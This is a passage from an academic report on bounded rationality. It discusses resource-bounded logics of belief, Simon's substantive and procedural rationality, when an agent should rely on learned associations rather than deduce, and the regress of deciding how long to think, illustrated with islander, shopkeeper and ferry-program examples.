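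Smets and Solaki apply the same costs and budget to two muddy children. One child knows that if she is clean, the other will not say no. She then hears the other say no. She must first contrapose her conditional to get "if the other child says no, I am muddy", which takes 5 units of time and 2 of memory. This leaves no time for modus ponens, so she never concludes that she is muddy. The numbers are illustrative. Smets and Solaki acknowledge that psychology so far supports ranking the rules by difficulty but not giving them exact numbers.

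Solaki, in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Resource-Bounded Agents*, explains why it matters which rule an agent uses. Alice knows that if a card has an even number on one side, the other side is red. She sees an 8 and concludes by modus ponens that the other side is red. She also sees a brown card and should conclude that its number is not even. This requires modus tollens, the step from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". Experiments suggest that people find modus tollens harder than modus ponens. Alice may not have time to apply it, or she may not have the rule at all. In Solaki's logic, agents can learn and forget rules.

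An islander who believes $p \to q$ and $q \to r$ might hear a gale ($p$) and infer that there will be no bread ($r$), yet smell fresh bread and fail to infer that there is no gale. Both conclusions take two steps, but the second needs modus tollens twice.

### Different beliefs for different occasions

People sometimes fail to use what they know for reasons other than effort. Elga and Rayo describe two people trying to complete an English word that ends in "MT". One writes "dreamt" and the other is stuck. Both know the word and how to spell it, and both would say yes if someone asked whether "dreamt" is an English word ending in "MT". The second person has this information available for answering that question, but not for completing the word.

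Elga and Rayo therefore represent a mind by an access table. Each row gives a type of situation and the degrees of belief that guide the agent's choices in it. These degrees of belief are coherent within a row but need not agree across rows. Elga and Rayo take this idea, called fragmentation, from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker.

Coherence would normally make the agent omniscient in every row. To avoid this, Elga and Rayo include possible worlds where words such as "and" and "not" follow different rules from ours. An agent can then be unsure about a complicated sentence just because it hasn't worked out how the parts fit together. A competent agent only has to know how these words apply to the sentences it is attending to. Even this can be demanding. A card player who is thinking about "it is an ace" and "it is a heart" might correctly give them probabilities of 4/52 and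 13/52, and give 1/52 to both being true. The player must then give exactly 16/52 to "it is an ace or a heart".

Thinking changes what the agent attends to. Suppose one of Moriarty's associates offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. The sentence is a contradiction because one part amounts to "it is sunny", another to "it is windy", and a third to "it is not both sunny and windy". Watson doesn't see this at first, but he attends to one part after another, and each time every row of his table comes to reflect a little more logic, until he gives the sentence probability 0 and declines the bet. At each point, he can compare the expected value of thinking about another part with that of deciding now. Unlike the omniscient shopkeeper, he can have a reason to think. Elga and Rayo admit that choosing what to think about also takes effort, and that a theory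 cannot provide guidance for every level of deciding how to decide.

A recent objection concerns chains of obvious steps. Suppose it is obvious to an agent that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third. If both facts are available in the same row, that row must also respect the entailment from the first formula to the third. Yet someone could answer questions about the two obvious entailments and be stuck on the longer one. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, which adapts this case from Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang, describes a simple machine that behaves this way. Given two formulas, it has a fixed time to turn one into the other by an inference rule, which is enough for each short transformation but not for the long one. The machine does not need separate sets of beliefs for this.

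The article argues more generally that limited access is not the same as fragmentation. It uses another of Stalnaker's machines as an example. This machine takes two whole numbers and reports whether their sum is even. One component detects whether the first number is even, another does the same for the second number, and a third combines their results. The machine carries information about whether the first number is even, but its output never depends on that fact alone. This information is not a fragment, because a fragment is supposed to guide behaviour in some situation.

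That is a good reason not to treat every failure of deduction as fragmentation. The article goes further and proposes that how a system processes its representations explains all limited access. But fragmentation still describes the crossword case well, because the stuck solver can use the spelling as soon as someone mentions the word.

### The easy-steps dilemma

In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper begin with the modest requirement that if something follows trivially from what a competent agent believes, the agent should be able to say so at once when asked. They count a consequence as trivial if the agent can derive it in at most $n$ uses of its rules, where $n$ depends on the agent.

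If a single use of any of its rules is trivial for our agent, the seemingly natural requirement that it believe all trivial consequences of its beliefs means that it must believe $q$, therefore also $r$, and in the end everything its rules can ever derive. Obvious steps add up in the same way for degrees of belief.

An agent that believes everything its rules let it derive is logically omniscient if those rules are complete. If an agent is not omniscient, some derivation from its beliefs leads to a statement it doesn't believe. The agent believes every line before the first such statement, so it has missed something that follows in a single easy step. In any model, then, the agent either is omniscient or misses an easy step.

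Impossible worlds don't solve the problem of logical omniscience. If anything can happen in them, the agent may fail to make even elementary deductions, as Bjerring also observes in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*. If they obey a weaker logic, the agent is omniscient about that logic. Belief levels are a partial exception. The agent takes every step of unit propagation without becoming logically omniscient, because unit propagation is incomplete. But an agent at level 0 still fails to see that Frank or Fred is rich, even though this requires splitting cases only once, which is also easy.

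The philosopher Mark Jago accepts that every non-omniscient agent misses some trivial consequence. He argues that it is always indeterminate which consequence this is, so nobody can rationally assert that the agent has missed a particular one. Bjerring and Skipper instead distinguish what an agent believes from what it can infer. They write $\langle n \rangle B\varphi$ for "the agent can come to believe $\varphi$ in at most $n$ steps". Before our agent reasons, it believes neither $q$ nor $r$, but $\langle 1 \rangle Bq$ and $\langle 2 \rangle Br$ are true. If someone asks about $q$, it takes one step and says yes.

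This avoids the collapse because the steps add up. If the agent needs one step to reach $p$ and two to reach $p \to q$, it needs $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$ to reach $q$. Suppose the agent can take only one step per question and remembers its answers. It can't answer the question about the bread if that comes first, but it gets both right if it is asked about the ferry and then the bread. People are often like this, which is why a teacher's leading questions can help.

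Smets and Solaki object that such a model doesn't make clear what fixes the number of steps or why reasoning stops there. In their own logic, the agent stops when it doesn't have enough resources left to apply the next rule. This explains the stopping point better, provided that someone can measure the resources each rule uses.

Soysal has a different objection. Someone who knows how to add 2 can say instantly that 19,822 + 2 is 19,824, even if she has never thought about the sum. It seems odd to deny that she knew it before anyone asked, since she could already act on it. Soysal therefore counts an agent as believing anything for which its algorithm would return "yes" within a short time, usually a few seconds.

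The dilemma remains, however. If each use of modus ponens takes our agent two seconds and the limit is three, it already believes $q$ but not $r$, though $r$ is one easy step from $q$. The agent still isn't omniscient, because the time limit is measured from what it has stored, not from its latest belief. Bjerring and Skipper would say that the agent can infer $q$ but doesn't yet believe it. For someone who only wants to predict the agent's answers, the two accounts differ largely in how they use the word "belief".

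### What the agent does instead

All of these models specify which deductions an agent makes, but not what it does instead of the deductions it leaves out. An agent that runs out of time at $q$ still has to decide whether to go to the shop, a decision the woman with thirty winters' experience would already have made.

An algorithmic model can represent an agent who answers by association if we drop the requirement of soundness, since the algorithm can then output "yes" on any basis. But the model takes the algorithm as given, and offers no way to compare a shortcut with the derivation it replaces. The step-cost logics of Smets and Solaki exclude such an agent, although the two have also worked with Francesco Berto on a logic of fast and slow thinking. The step-cost logics cover only the costs of sound rules, partly because nobody could measure a cost for every possible combination of premises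 and conclusion. In Solaki's version, an agent that tries to learn an unsound rule, such as "the wind is up, so there will be no bread", learns nothing.

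## Substantive and procedural rationality, and the two ways to fail

An agent that runs out of time halfway through a derivation still has to act. We can judge it by whether its action served its goals, or by whether it thought sensibly with the time it had. In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon called the first standard substantive rationality and the second procedural rationality. He observed that economists usually meant the first by "rationality" and psychologists the second, and that the two professions hardly talked to each other.

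### Simon's two standards

Behaviour is substantively rational if it is appropriate for achieving given goals within given conditions and constraints. It is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. We can work out the substantively rational action from the agent's goals and circumstances alone, without knowing how the agent thinks.

Simon's example is someone who wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals without too many or too few calories. Given the prices and contents of the available foods, there is only one substantively rational solution. The simplex algorithm, a standard method, finds it, but a shopper who guessed the same diet by luck would have made an equally rational choice in the substantive sense. Someone studying procedural rationality would ask how the shopper found the diet and how much work that took compared with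 other methods.

A travelling salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a number of towns has a harder problem. In principle he can list every route and pick the shortest. With 20 towns there are about $6 \times 10^{16}$ routes, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need about two years. With 25 towns it would need about ten million years. Methods have improved greatly since 1976 and have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of places, but no published method is fast in every case. Simon saw no point in prescribing a best route if nobody can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. For such problems, he wrote, a theory of rationality has to be about efficient ways of finding good solutions.

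An omniscient being would have no use for such a theory because, as Simon remarked, it faces no questions of computational efficiency.

Simon took expert chess players as a model of what a limited agent can do. They seldom consider as many as 100 of the immense number of possible continuations before a move. They have memorised many common patterns of pieces and ways to exploit them, so a familiar pattern brings a promising move to mind. These learned links are associations, and Simon counted them as part of the core of a player's procedural rationality. The player stops searching when a move seems good enough, which Simon called satisficing.

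### How the terms shifted

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good drew a similar distinction in the language of decision theory. An agent's utility for an outcome measures how much it wants that outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good's Type 1 rationality means maximising expected utility while ignoring the time and effort spent thinking. Type 2 is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", a definition Russell and Subramanian quote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

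In *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, Doyle (1992) equates Type 1 rationality with substantive rationality and Type 2 with procedural rationality. The match is close but imperfect. Simon's substantive standard refers to the agent's circumstances, whereas Good's Type 1 refers to its expectations, and these differ whenever the agent lacks information. Simon's "appropriate deliberation" also allows a player to stop at a good enough move without asking whether further search would be worthwhile.

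Doyle mainly wanted to persuade researchers in artificial intelligence that logic alone cannot guide a reasoner. An agent whose only rule is to make every sound inference will waste its time on conclusions like "a gale is blowing or the school is shut". By the standard of rational choice, it should make the available inference with the highest expected utility, even if that inference is unsound. The agent doesn't have to calculate the utilities. Doyle calls a choice implicitly rational if it is the best one available but the agent didn't work that out. For example, soldiers who hear the whistle of a shell may die if they stop to decide whether it is dangerous, and they usually lose little by diving to the ground at once.

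Bisquert and colleagues cite Simon, Good and Doyle but use the terms differently. They call reasoning substantively irrational when its result conflicts with the agent's own explicit goals and beliefs, as in their example of an agent that eats fat although its goals and beliefs favour healthy food. They attribute such failures to incomplete information, because the agent may lack some of the beliefs or preferences it needs for complete reasoning. They link procedural irrationality to limits on time and memory, which force the agent to choose where to apply its effort.

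The change of meaning matters when an agent's beliefs are false. Suppose the shop has started baking its own bread and nobody has told the ferry program, whose goal is to help visitors get bread. On a windy morning it advises a visitor not to go. This advice is not substantively irrational by Bisquert and colleagues' definition, because it agrees with everything the program believes, but it is by Simon's, because the visitor could have had bread. Another visitor believes the program but goes to the shop anyway on an impulse, and comes home with a loaf. His trip is substantively irrational by Bisquert and colleagues' definition, because it went against his beliefs, but not by Simon's, because he got the bread.

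Incomplete information is also a poor explanation for the fat-eating agent's behaviour, since the agent already has the beliefs and goals that favour healthy food. Doyle distinguishes ignorance from irrationality. Decision theory uses probabilities because agents don't know everything, and an agent that acts on wrong information may do badly without being irrational.

From here on, behaviour is "substantively rational", in Simon's sense, if it suits the agent's goals in its actual circumstances, however the agent arrived at it. It is "procedurally rational" if it results from appropriate deliberation, given the agent's limits.

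### The four combinations

An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other. Three of the four examples below use the shopkeeper who has 43 boxes of 47 rolls and needs 2,000 rolls. The other uses the islander with thirty winters' experience.

| | The action suits the goal | The action does not suit the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate deliberation | The shopkeeper multiplies, finds that she has 2,021 rolls, and doesn't buy an extra box | The islander hears the wind, trusts an association that is right 95% of the time, and stays at home. The ferry came in before the gale, and the shop has bread |
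| Poor deliberation | The shopkeeper has time to multiply but tosses a coin, which comes down against the extra box | The shopkeeper has time to multiply but tosses a coin, and buys a box she doesn't need |

The shopkeeper deliberates equally badly in both cases in the bottom row, which differ only because of the coin. A fixed or random rule will sometimes pick the best action, just as, in Doyle's comparison, a stopped clock is right twice a day. Because performance in a single case is largely luck, Thorstad, in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, judges a way of thinking by how it performs across many similar problems.

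Over many such fairs, tossing the coin would cost the shopkeeper an average of £21 per fair, against £6 if she multiplies. Half the time she would pay £12 for a box, which adds £6 to the average. The other half she would go without and run short in half of those cases, at a cost of £60 each time, which adds £15. The islander's habit, by contrast, may serve her well over many windy mornings, even though it fails one time in twenty.

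More thought doesn't always lead to better decisions. In an experiment that Simon describes, people had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence that was 70% one symbol and 30% another. Someone who always predicts the common symbol is right 70% of the time. Most people looked for a pattern instead, and so guessed each symbol about as often as it occurred, which made them right only about 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$).

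### When to guess and when to deduce

Whether the islander should trust the wind depends on what a mistake would cost and how much work it takes to avoid one. Suppose the association is right with probability $r$, a wrong answer costs $L$, and deduction always gives the right answer but costs $c$ more than the association. If she associates, she has a probability $1-r$ of losing $L$. If she deduces, she pays $c$ for certain. To keep her expected cost down, she should associate when

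$$(1-r)L < c.$$

We can measure both effort and losses in minutes of trouble. Suppose she could use the ferry company's rules, the tide table and the shop's delivery arrangements to work out whether there will be bread, and that this takes 9 minutes longer than listening to the wind. If $r = 0.95$, the switch comes at $L = 9/0.05 = 180$. On an ordinary morning a mistake causes her an hour's trouble, so the association has an expected loss of 3 minutes and she should use it. If she has to feed a wedding party, a mistake might cause ten hours' trouble. The association then has an expected loss of 30 minutes, and she should do the deduction.

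So far the deduction has been infallible and there has been no hurry. In practice, a premise may be false or the derivation may take too long. Let $s$ be the probability that the deduction gives a right answer in time, and suppose that a late answer is as bad as a wrong one. Deducing now has an expected cost of $c + (1-s)L$, so she should associate when

$$(s-r)L < c.$$

If one ferry rule in her notes might be out of date and $s$ falls to 0.97, the stakes at which she should switch to deduction rise from 180 to 450. If $s$ is lower than $r$, she should never deduce, however high the stakes and even if deduction takes no effort. For the ferry program, $s$ is lower than $r$ once the shop has its own oven.

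Doyle's example is an agent that can either toss a coin or calculate the best choice. He treats the two methods as equally demanding if the agent has unlimited calculating ability or no deadline. Then $c = 0$, $s = 1$ and $r = 0.5$, and the condition for tossing becomes $L/2 < 0$, which is never true, so tossing the coin is irrational. If the calculation takes longer than the agent has, then $s = 0$, and the expected loss is $L/2$ for the coin and $c + L$ for the calculation. Tossing the coin is now rational, even though it is no more reliable than before.

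An agent can often combine the two methods by trying to deduce and falling back on the association just before the deadline. Suppose that the deduction finishes in time with probability $t$ and is always right when it does. The combined method has an expected cost of $c + (1-t)(1-r)L$, which is less than the cost of associating at once when

$$t(1-r)L > c.$$

With $t = 0.9$, $r = 0.95$ and $c = 9$, the deduction is worth trying whenever $L$ is above 200. Without the fallback, it would never be worth trying, because the 90% chance of finishing is lower than the 95% chance of guessing right.

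### What the agent has to know

An agent can use these rules without any idea of the right answer, but it needs reasonable estimates of $r$, $L$, $c$ and, if the deduction can fail, $s$ or $t$.

The estimate of $r$ matters most when $r$ is close to 1. With $c = 9$, the switch comes at 90 minutes for $r = 0.90$, at 180 for $r = 0.95$ and at 900 for $r = 0.99$. If the islander thinks her association is right 99% of the time when it is really right 95% of the time, she will rely on it even when a mistake would lose her 800 minutes. On average she will then lose 40 minutes, which she could have avoided with 9 minutes' work.

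She also needs the accuracy figure for the kind of case she faces. An association that is right on 95% of windy mornings over the year might be right on 99% of them in winter but 60% in August, when a bigger ferry runs. Doyle raises the same difficulty about default rules, which let a program assume something unless it has contrary evidence. Different rules suit different populations, so whoever chooses the rule has to choose the population first. To keep the estimate up to date, the agent must also sometimes find out the right answer, because if the islander stays home every windy morning, she won't learn when she was wrong.

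The effort a deduction will take is hard to predict because nobody knows how long a derivation is before finding it. How much a mistake matters depends on whom it affects. Doyle points out that an artificial agent's preferences can differ from those of its user and its designer. If the ferry program considers only its own computing time, it will guess far too often, because it ignores the harm to the visitor, who goes without bread when a guess is wrong.

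### The value of a computation

The choice between guessing and deducing is a special case of a theory by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. They define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice of action, minus the utility lost to the time it takes. In the islander's case, these two quantities are $(1-r)L$ and $c$. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999) summarises two reasons from their work for not computing: the agent may lose more from the delay than it stands to gain, or the result may be unable to change what the agent does. For example, if the shopkeeper's supplier offers her the extra box for free, she doesn't need to multiply, because she should take the box whatever the answer is.

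An example in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) shows how little a calculation can be worth. Someone is given a 500-digit number and can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if the number is not prime and nothing if it is. If the number was chosen at random, the probability that it is prime is about 1 in 1,150, so taking the bet without any calculation pays about $199.83 on average. Testing the number first and then choosing the better option would raise the average to about $199.91, so the test is worth about 9 cents.

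A coherent agent would already be certain whether the number is prime, so Lipman uses impossible worlds and describes computation as ruling them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reports a different suggestion by Good, in which the agent imagines an accomplice who knows the answer but reveals only part of it. The agent can then be coherently uncertain about what the accomplice knows. However, this uncertainty is no longer about the mathematical fact itself.

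Real methods of inference can hurt an agent even apart from the time and other resources they use. Thorstad cites research in which simple rules that ignore much of the evidence beat more complicated ones, because the complicated rules fit accidental features of past cases. In the notation above, $s$ can therefore be lower than $r$ even when there is no deadline. On the usual Bayesian account, by contrast, thinking can fail to be worthwhile only because it uses resources. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes it as lore that free information can never hurt an agent, and that in any apparent exception the learning was not really free.

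Psychologists use similar ideas to explain how people think. In resource-rational analysis, a method associated with Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, the researcher specifies a problem, the mental operations available to a person, and the time and effort each operation takes. She then works out which strategy best balances accuracy against time and effort, compares it with what people do, and revises her assumptions if the two don't match.

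The freedom to revise those assumptions is a weakness. Doyle notes that for any history of behaviour, it seems possible to find preferences that make every action rational. The same problem arises if a researcher can adjust mental costs until the observed strategy comes out best. Such explanations are convincing only if the researcher measures the costs independently, or estimates them from one task and then uses them to predict behaviour in another.

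Simon describes experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people seemed to ignore both the prior probabilities and the reliability of new evidence. In other experiments, which Ward Edwards reviewed, people gave new evidence too little weight compared with their priors. The problems in these laboratory experiments were simple enough for people to do the Bayesian calculation. A single explanation based on saving effort will not explain why the errors go in opposite directions.

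Jennifer Carr objects that it is hard for theories of bounded rationality to give verdicts that are neither conventional nor heavily dependent on context. Her main example, as Thorstad describes it, is a theory on which calling a belief rational serves to keep a community to a shared set of rules for forming beliefs. Many different sets would be equally good at producing true beliefs, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Thorstad replies that this theory is one of several options and that bounded rationality doesn't require it. On his view, what is rational for a person depends on her own abilities and the time and effort it takes to use them. The guess-or-deduce rule, for example, gives different advice to someone who can do the deduction in 2 minutes and someone who needs 20 because their abilities differ, whatever their community's conventions.

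### Deciding how long to think

Estimating the value of a computation also takes thought. Suppose a mistake loses the islander 60 minutes on half of her windy mornings, the ordinary ones, and 600 minutes on the other half, the important ones. She loses an average of 16.5 minutes if she always associates and spends 9 if she always deduces. If she associates on ordinary mornings and deduces on important ones, the average falls to 6, but she has to check her diary to see which kind of morning it is. Since this saves an average of 3 minutes compared with always deducing, the check is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. Working out whether the check is worthwhile would take time too, and so would deciding whether to work it out.

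In 1967, Leonard Savage observed that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit to comply fully with expected utility theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his draft added that he was inclined to believe it couldn't but was unable to prove this.

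Doyle's practical answer is that the extra information from each higher level of deliberation soon shrinks to nothing, so most systems use a well-chosen default at the first or second level. His theoretical answer is that an agent that stops deliberating has in effect made the decisions for all the higher levels at once. We can call the stopping point rational if it still looks rational given the beliefs and preferences the agent ends up with. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called such decisions ratified.

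The practical answer depends on somebody having chosen a good default. The theoretical answer is too easy to satisfy, because an agent that stops early may never learn anything that would make it regret stopping. If the islander never goes to the shop in a gale, she won't find out that it has bought an oven, and she will keep believing that she is right to stay at home.

Lipman's question was whether economists contradict themselves when they describe people as too limited to choose the best action and yet able to choose the best way of deciding. He starts with a set of actions and adds the procedures for choosing among them, such as using a calculator. The agent may not know how well these procedures work, so he adds ways of choosing between them, such as buying a book of algorithms, and so on. He wants a set of options $O$ for which this process adds nothing new:

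$$O = D(U(O)),$$

where $U$ gives the agent's uncertainty about a set of options and $D$ gives all the options it has once it can also try to reduce that uncertainty. Such a set is called a fixed point.

The process does not always stop after levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, a procedure that carries out a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on without end belongs to none of these levels, because it draws on all of them. Lipman adds a further level for such procedures, and then more levels beyond that. He proves that the process eventually stops, as long as no single computation can use too many aspects of the agent's uncertainty. He argues that we have to assume the agent picks whatever looks best to it from the resulting set, since nothing else would explain its choice.

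This shows that economists aren't contradicting themselves, but it doesn't help an agent. The proof shows that a suitable set exists but not how to construct it, and it takes the agent's view of its options as given, even if that view is mistaken. Lipman says explicitly that the economist, not the agent, goes through the levels.

Russell and Subramanian have a more useful proposal for someone who builds agents. They ask which program would do best on a given machine in a given range of situations, and they call an agent that runs such a program bounded-optimal. They reject the idea that an agent should work out the best way to deliberate about each decision, because that problem is often harder than the original one. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a bounded-optimal program always exists, because a machine with finite speed and memory can run only finitely many programs,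 and one of them, or a small group of equivalent ones, must do best.

In the islander's case, this means comparing whole policies. If it takes her 1 minute to check her diary, checking every time averages 7 minutes and is the best of the policies above. If it takes 4 minutes, the average rises to 10 and she should always deduce. Somebody has to make this comparison, but only once, and the agent can then follow the policy without thinking about it. The designer may fail to find the best program, but that difficulty no longer involves a regress within each decision.

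In *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, Thorstad (2022) attributes the regress to treating all the levels as one problem. A person faces several separate problems: what to do, how to decide what to do, and perhaps how to choose a way of deciding. Each has its own rational answer, and a person can answer one without first answering the others. Most people can act on only the first few levels. Even if someone could think about the twelfth, the rational response there would probably be to do nothing. At the second level, people can respond to a feeling that an answer came too easily or that they are making no progress, without needing an elaborate theory of their own thinking.

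This seems like the right answer to Savage's fear of paradox. If, as Doyle also holds, a choice can be rational even though the agent didn't calculate that it was, there need not be an endless series of calculations behind it. But the agent still has no method for finding the rational answer at each level, so it depends on experience or a good designer for that.

### Can it be rational to act irrationally?

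The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. Thorstad illustrates the problem with someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room for less than $150 within five miles, with at least three stars and breakfast, and she takes the first one that qualifies. This is a sensible way to choose, but it may lead her to pass over an excellent $100 room six miles away and take a barely satisfactory one at almost $150. If someone showed her both, she would probably change her mind. It is unclear how a rational method can produce an irrational booking, or whether we should call the booking irrational at all.

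One response is to call an action rational whenever it results from rational deliberation. Thorstad attributes this view to Simon and most of his successors. Thorstad's main objection uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, when it actually costs 5, because they treat "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00".

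There is evidence that people who make this mistake sense that they might be wrong, but it may be reasonable for them not to check, since checking every quick answer would waste a lot of time. Thorstad wants to say that such a person reasoned badly and reached an irrational belief, but managed her thinking rationally. If rationality passes down from each level to the next, that combination is impossible, and her answer of 10 cents was not irrational.

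A second response is to lower the standard, so that any satisfactory action counts as rational. The hotel booking then counts as rational, but so does the decision of a woman imagined by the philosopher Michael Slote. She turns down a higher price for her house because a lower one is good enough, although she could have had the extra money without delay or risk. Thorstad replies that she could at least have given the extra money to charity. He adds that people who learn of their mistakes in puzzles like the bat and ball usually withdraw their answers rather than insist that the answers were good enough.

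Thorstad's own solution, level separation, is to judge each level directly by the best option available at that level. The hotel booking is irrational if another room had higher expected utility. Taking the first suitable room is a rational method if no other method has higher expected utility once we count the effort. One verdict is about the booking and the other is about the method, so they don't conflict, and Knight's paradox disappears.

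Simon's two terms already allow much of this, since we can use them to call the booking procedurally rational and substantively irrational. But Thorstad applies the procedural standard to the method, not to the booking. He also judges actions by their expected utility, while the substantive standard used here is whether they actually suit the agent's goals. The islander who stays at home on the one morning in twenty when there is bread fails this substantive standard, but she may well have maximised expected utility.

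The distinction can affect whether someone gets help. Thorstad describes a mother who is so occupied with work, food and bills that she takes out a loan she cannot repay, and her family loses its home. She allocated her attention as well as she could, but she borrowed too much. If society should rescue people only from misfortunes they didn't bring on themselves by irrational choices, it has to decide which choice counts. She gets no help if it is the loan, but she should have a home if it is the way she divided her attention. Thorstad also argues that the loan must have been irrational because her family can blame her for it. That is less convincing, since they might be angry about the result and still accept that she did her best.

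Under level separation, an agent that relies on associations should treat a wrong answer differently from the method that produced it. When the islander learns that there was bread after all, she should correct her belief about the bread at once. But she has no reason yet to stop trusting the wind, because she expected one failure in twenty. If the wind misleads her five times in a row, she should check whether something has changed, such as the shop buying an oven. If her association were still right 95% of the time and the mornings were independent, that would happen only about once in three million runs of five.

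## What counts as an association, and what gap it fills

An association is a learned link between ideas that is not guaranteed to hold. The islander is assessing one when she asks whether to keep trusting the wind. Remembered results, rules of thumb and statistics can produce the same quick answer, but an agent needs different reasons for trusting each.

### A link is not a claim

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, two ideas are associated if bringing one to mind reliably brings up the other, with no further thought in between. For many English speakers, "salt" brings up "pepper". The link comes from past experience, often from how frequently the two ideas have occurred together. It can't be true or false, although the judgements it leads someone to make can be. Someone who thinks of green whenever she thinks of toucans has not thereby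 judged that any toucan is green.

In *Semantic Memory* (1966), a thesis written under Herbert Simon, Quillian built a computer model of memory out of associative links. Each meaning of a word has a node linked to the words that define it, which are linked in turn to the words that define them. The links from "machine" soon lead to the fact that machines have moving parts, and much later to the stop that keeps a typewriter's carriage from flying off. To save space, Quillian wanted the memory to hold only facts that a program could not infer from the others.

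Quillian's links carry labels, one of which marks a thing as a member of a larger class. Labelled links can support a deduction. For example, if typewriters are machines and all machines have moving parts, then typewriters have moving parts. In this report, such links count as stored statements, not associations.

Bisquert, Croitoru and colleagues (2017), in *Formalizing Cognitive Acceptance of Arguments*, start instead from bare pairs of ideas that people supply. One pair joins buying Sheba, a brand of cat food, with owning a cat. They translate it by hand into the rule that if someone buys Sheba, that person owns a cat. The translator adds the rule's direction and the claim that every buyer has a cat, neither of which is in the pair.

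Psychologists usually define association by how the mind arrives at an answer. Sloman (1996), in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning*, gives the example of working out change at a cash register, where the answer sometimes comes to mind immediately and sometimes requires arithmetic. Sloman attributes the first case to an associative system, which depends on similarity and on which things have occurred close together in time, and the second to a rule-based system, which works on symbols with a logical structure.

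In their reply, *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) object that this contrast merges several older ones that don't match. They suggest calling an inference associative if and only if shared features or closeness in time can account for it. This criterion is clear enough to test, but it concerns where an answer comes from, not whether an agent may rely on it. The definition used here concerns whether the answer is guaranteed to be correct, so an association can take the form of a rule, as it does for Bisquert and colleagues. An agent that applies modus ponens to "if the wind is up, there will be no bread" takes a sound step, but the conditional itself isn't guaranteed to be true.

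### Near neighbours

A cached consequence is a conclusion that an agent once deduced and then stored, so that it can recall it without deducing it again. If the shopkeeper remembers from last year's fair that 43 boxes of 47 rolls make 2,021 rolls, the number may come to her as quickly as "pepper" does after "salt", but it originally came from a sound calculation.

The boundary is less clear when someone makes the same inference so often that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the premises come to bring the conclusion to mind by themselves. Suppose a retired ferry clerk used to work out from the sailing rules, every windy morning, that the shop would have no bread, and now just expects it. His expectation began as a cached consequence, and it stays reliable as long as the sailing rules and the shop's deliveries stay the same. But if he has forgotten his reasons, news that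 the shop has bought an oven won't prompt him to withdraw the conclusion, so he is no better protected than the woman who learned from thirty winters of wind.

A program with the default rule "a gale means no bread, unless the shop has had a special delivery" drops the conclusion that there is no bread when it receives information about a delivery. Reasons don't undo an association in this way. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and vomits. She may learn that the fish was poisoned and that lutefisk is normally harmless, but the smell will still make her feel sick. To weaken the association, she needs new experiences, such as smelling the dish many times without falling ill.

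It is harder to classify an islander who hears the wind, remembers the special delivery and sets off for the shop. If she thought of empty shelves but reasoned her way past the thought, she has an association. If the thought never arose, she is probably using a default. Psychologists disagree about how many human attitudes resist reasons. In some experiments, people read about a man who seems to have broken into a building and ransacked it, and then learn that he was saving people from a fire. Their opinion of him changes at once, even on tests designed to measure automatic reactions.

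"The shop has no bread on 95% of windy mornings" is a statistical conditional. It is true or false, and an agent can combine it with other figures by the rules of probability. The woman may have formed her association from the same mornings, but she may have no figure in mind.

Gigerenzer and Regier mention the Bayesian network, a kind of program that is hard to classify. It stores probabilities that connect statements and updates them together. Like Sloman's associative system, it weighs many inexact connections at once, but it explicitly follows the rules of probability. If the stored figures imply a 95% chance that the shop has no bread, the program has deduced that chance. It goes beyond deduction only if it then drops the figure and reports that there is no bread.

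Finally, a heuristic may only put a search in a good order. A SAT solver has to choose which value to try first, and a bad choice wastes time without making the final answer wrong. Simon's chess players use memory in a similar way when a familiar pattern suggests a move and they work out where it leads before playing it. But if a player has three seconds left and plays the suggested move unchecked, the same link in memory stands in for the analysis.

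### A costly step or a missing premise

Bisquert and colleagues treat both too much effort and too little knowledge as reasons to use an association, but the two leave different gaps. When a step takes too much effort, the answer follows from the agent's knowledge base, but deriving it takes more time or memory than the agent can spare. When a premise is missing, the answer doesn't follow from the knowledge base, however long the agent reasons.

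Suppose an association leads an agent from $A$ to $C$. If $C$ follows from the knowledge base together with $A$, the association has saved the agent some work. If "not $C$" follows, the agent has made a mistake that deduction would have exposed. If neither follows, the agent has in effect added "if $A$, then $C$" to its knowledge base.

The same association can fill either gap, depending on who has it. Bisquert and colleagues, who worked on a French research project about durum wheat, describe people who connect "bio" with sustainable farming and so accept an argument for bio-fertilisers, neglecting what they call extensive damage to the soil. An economist who has never heard of the damage lacks a premise, while an agronomist who knows all the relevant facts but answers in a hurry has skipped a step.

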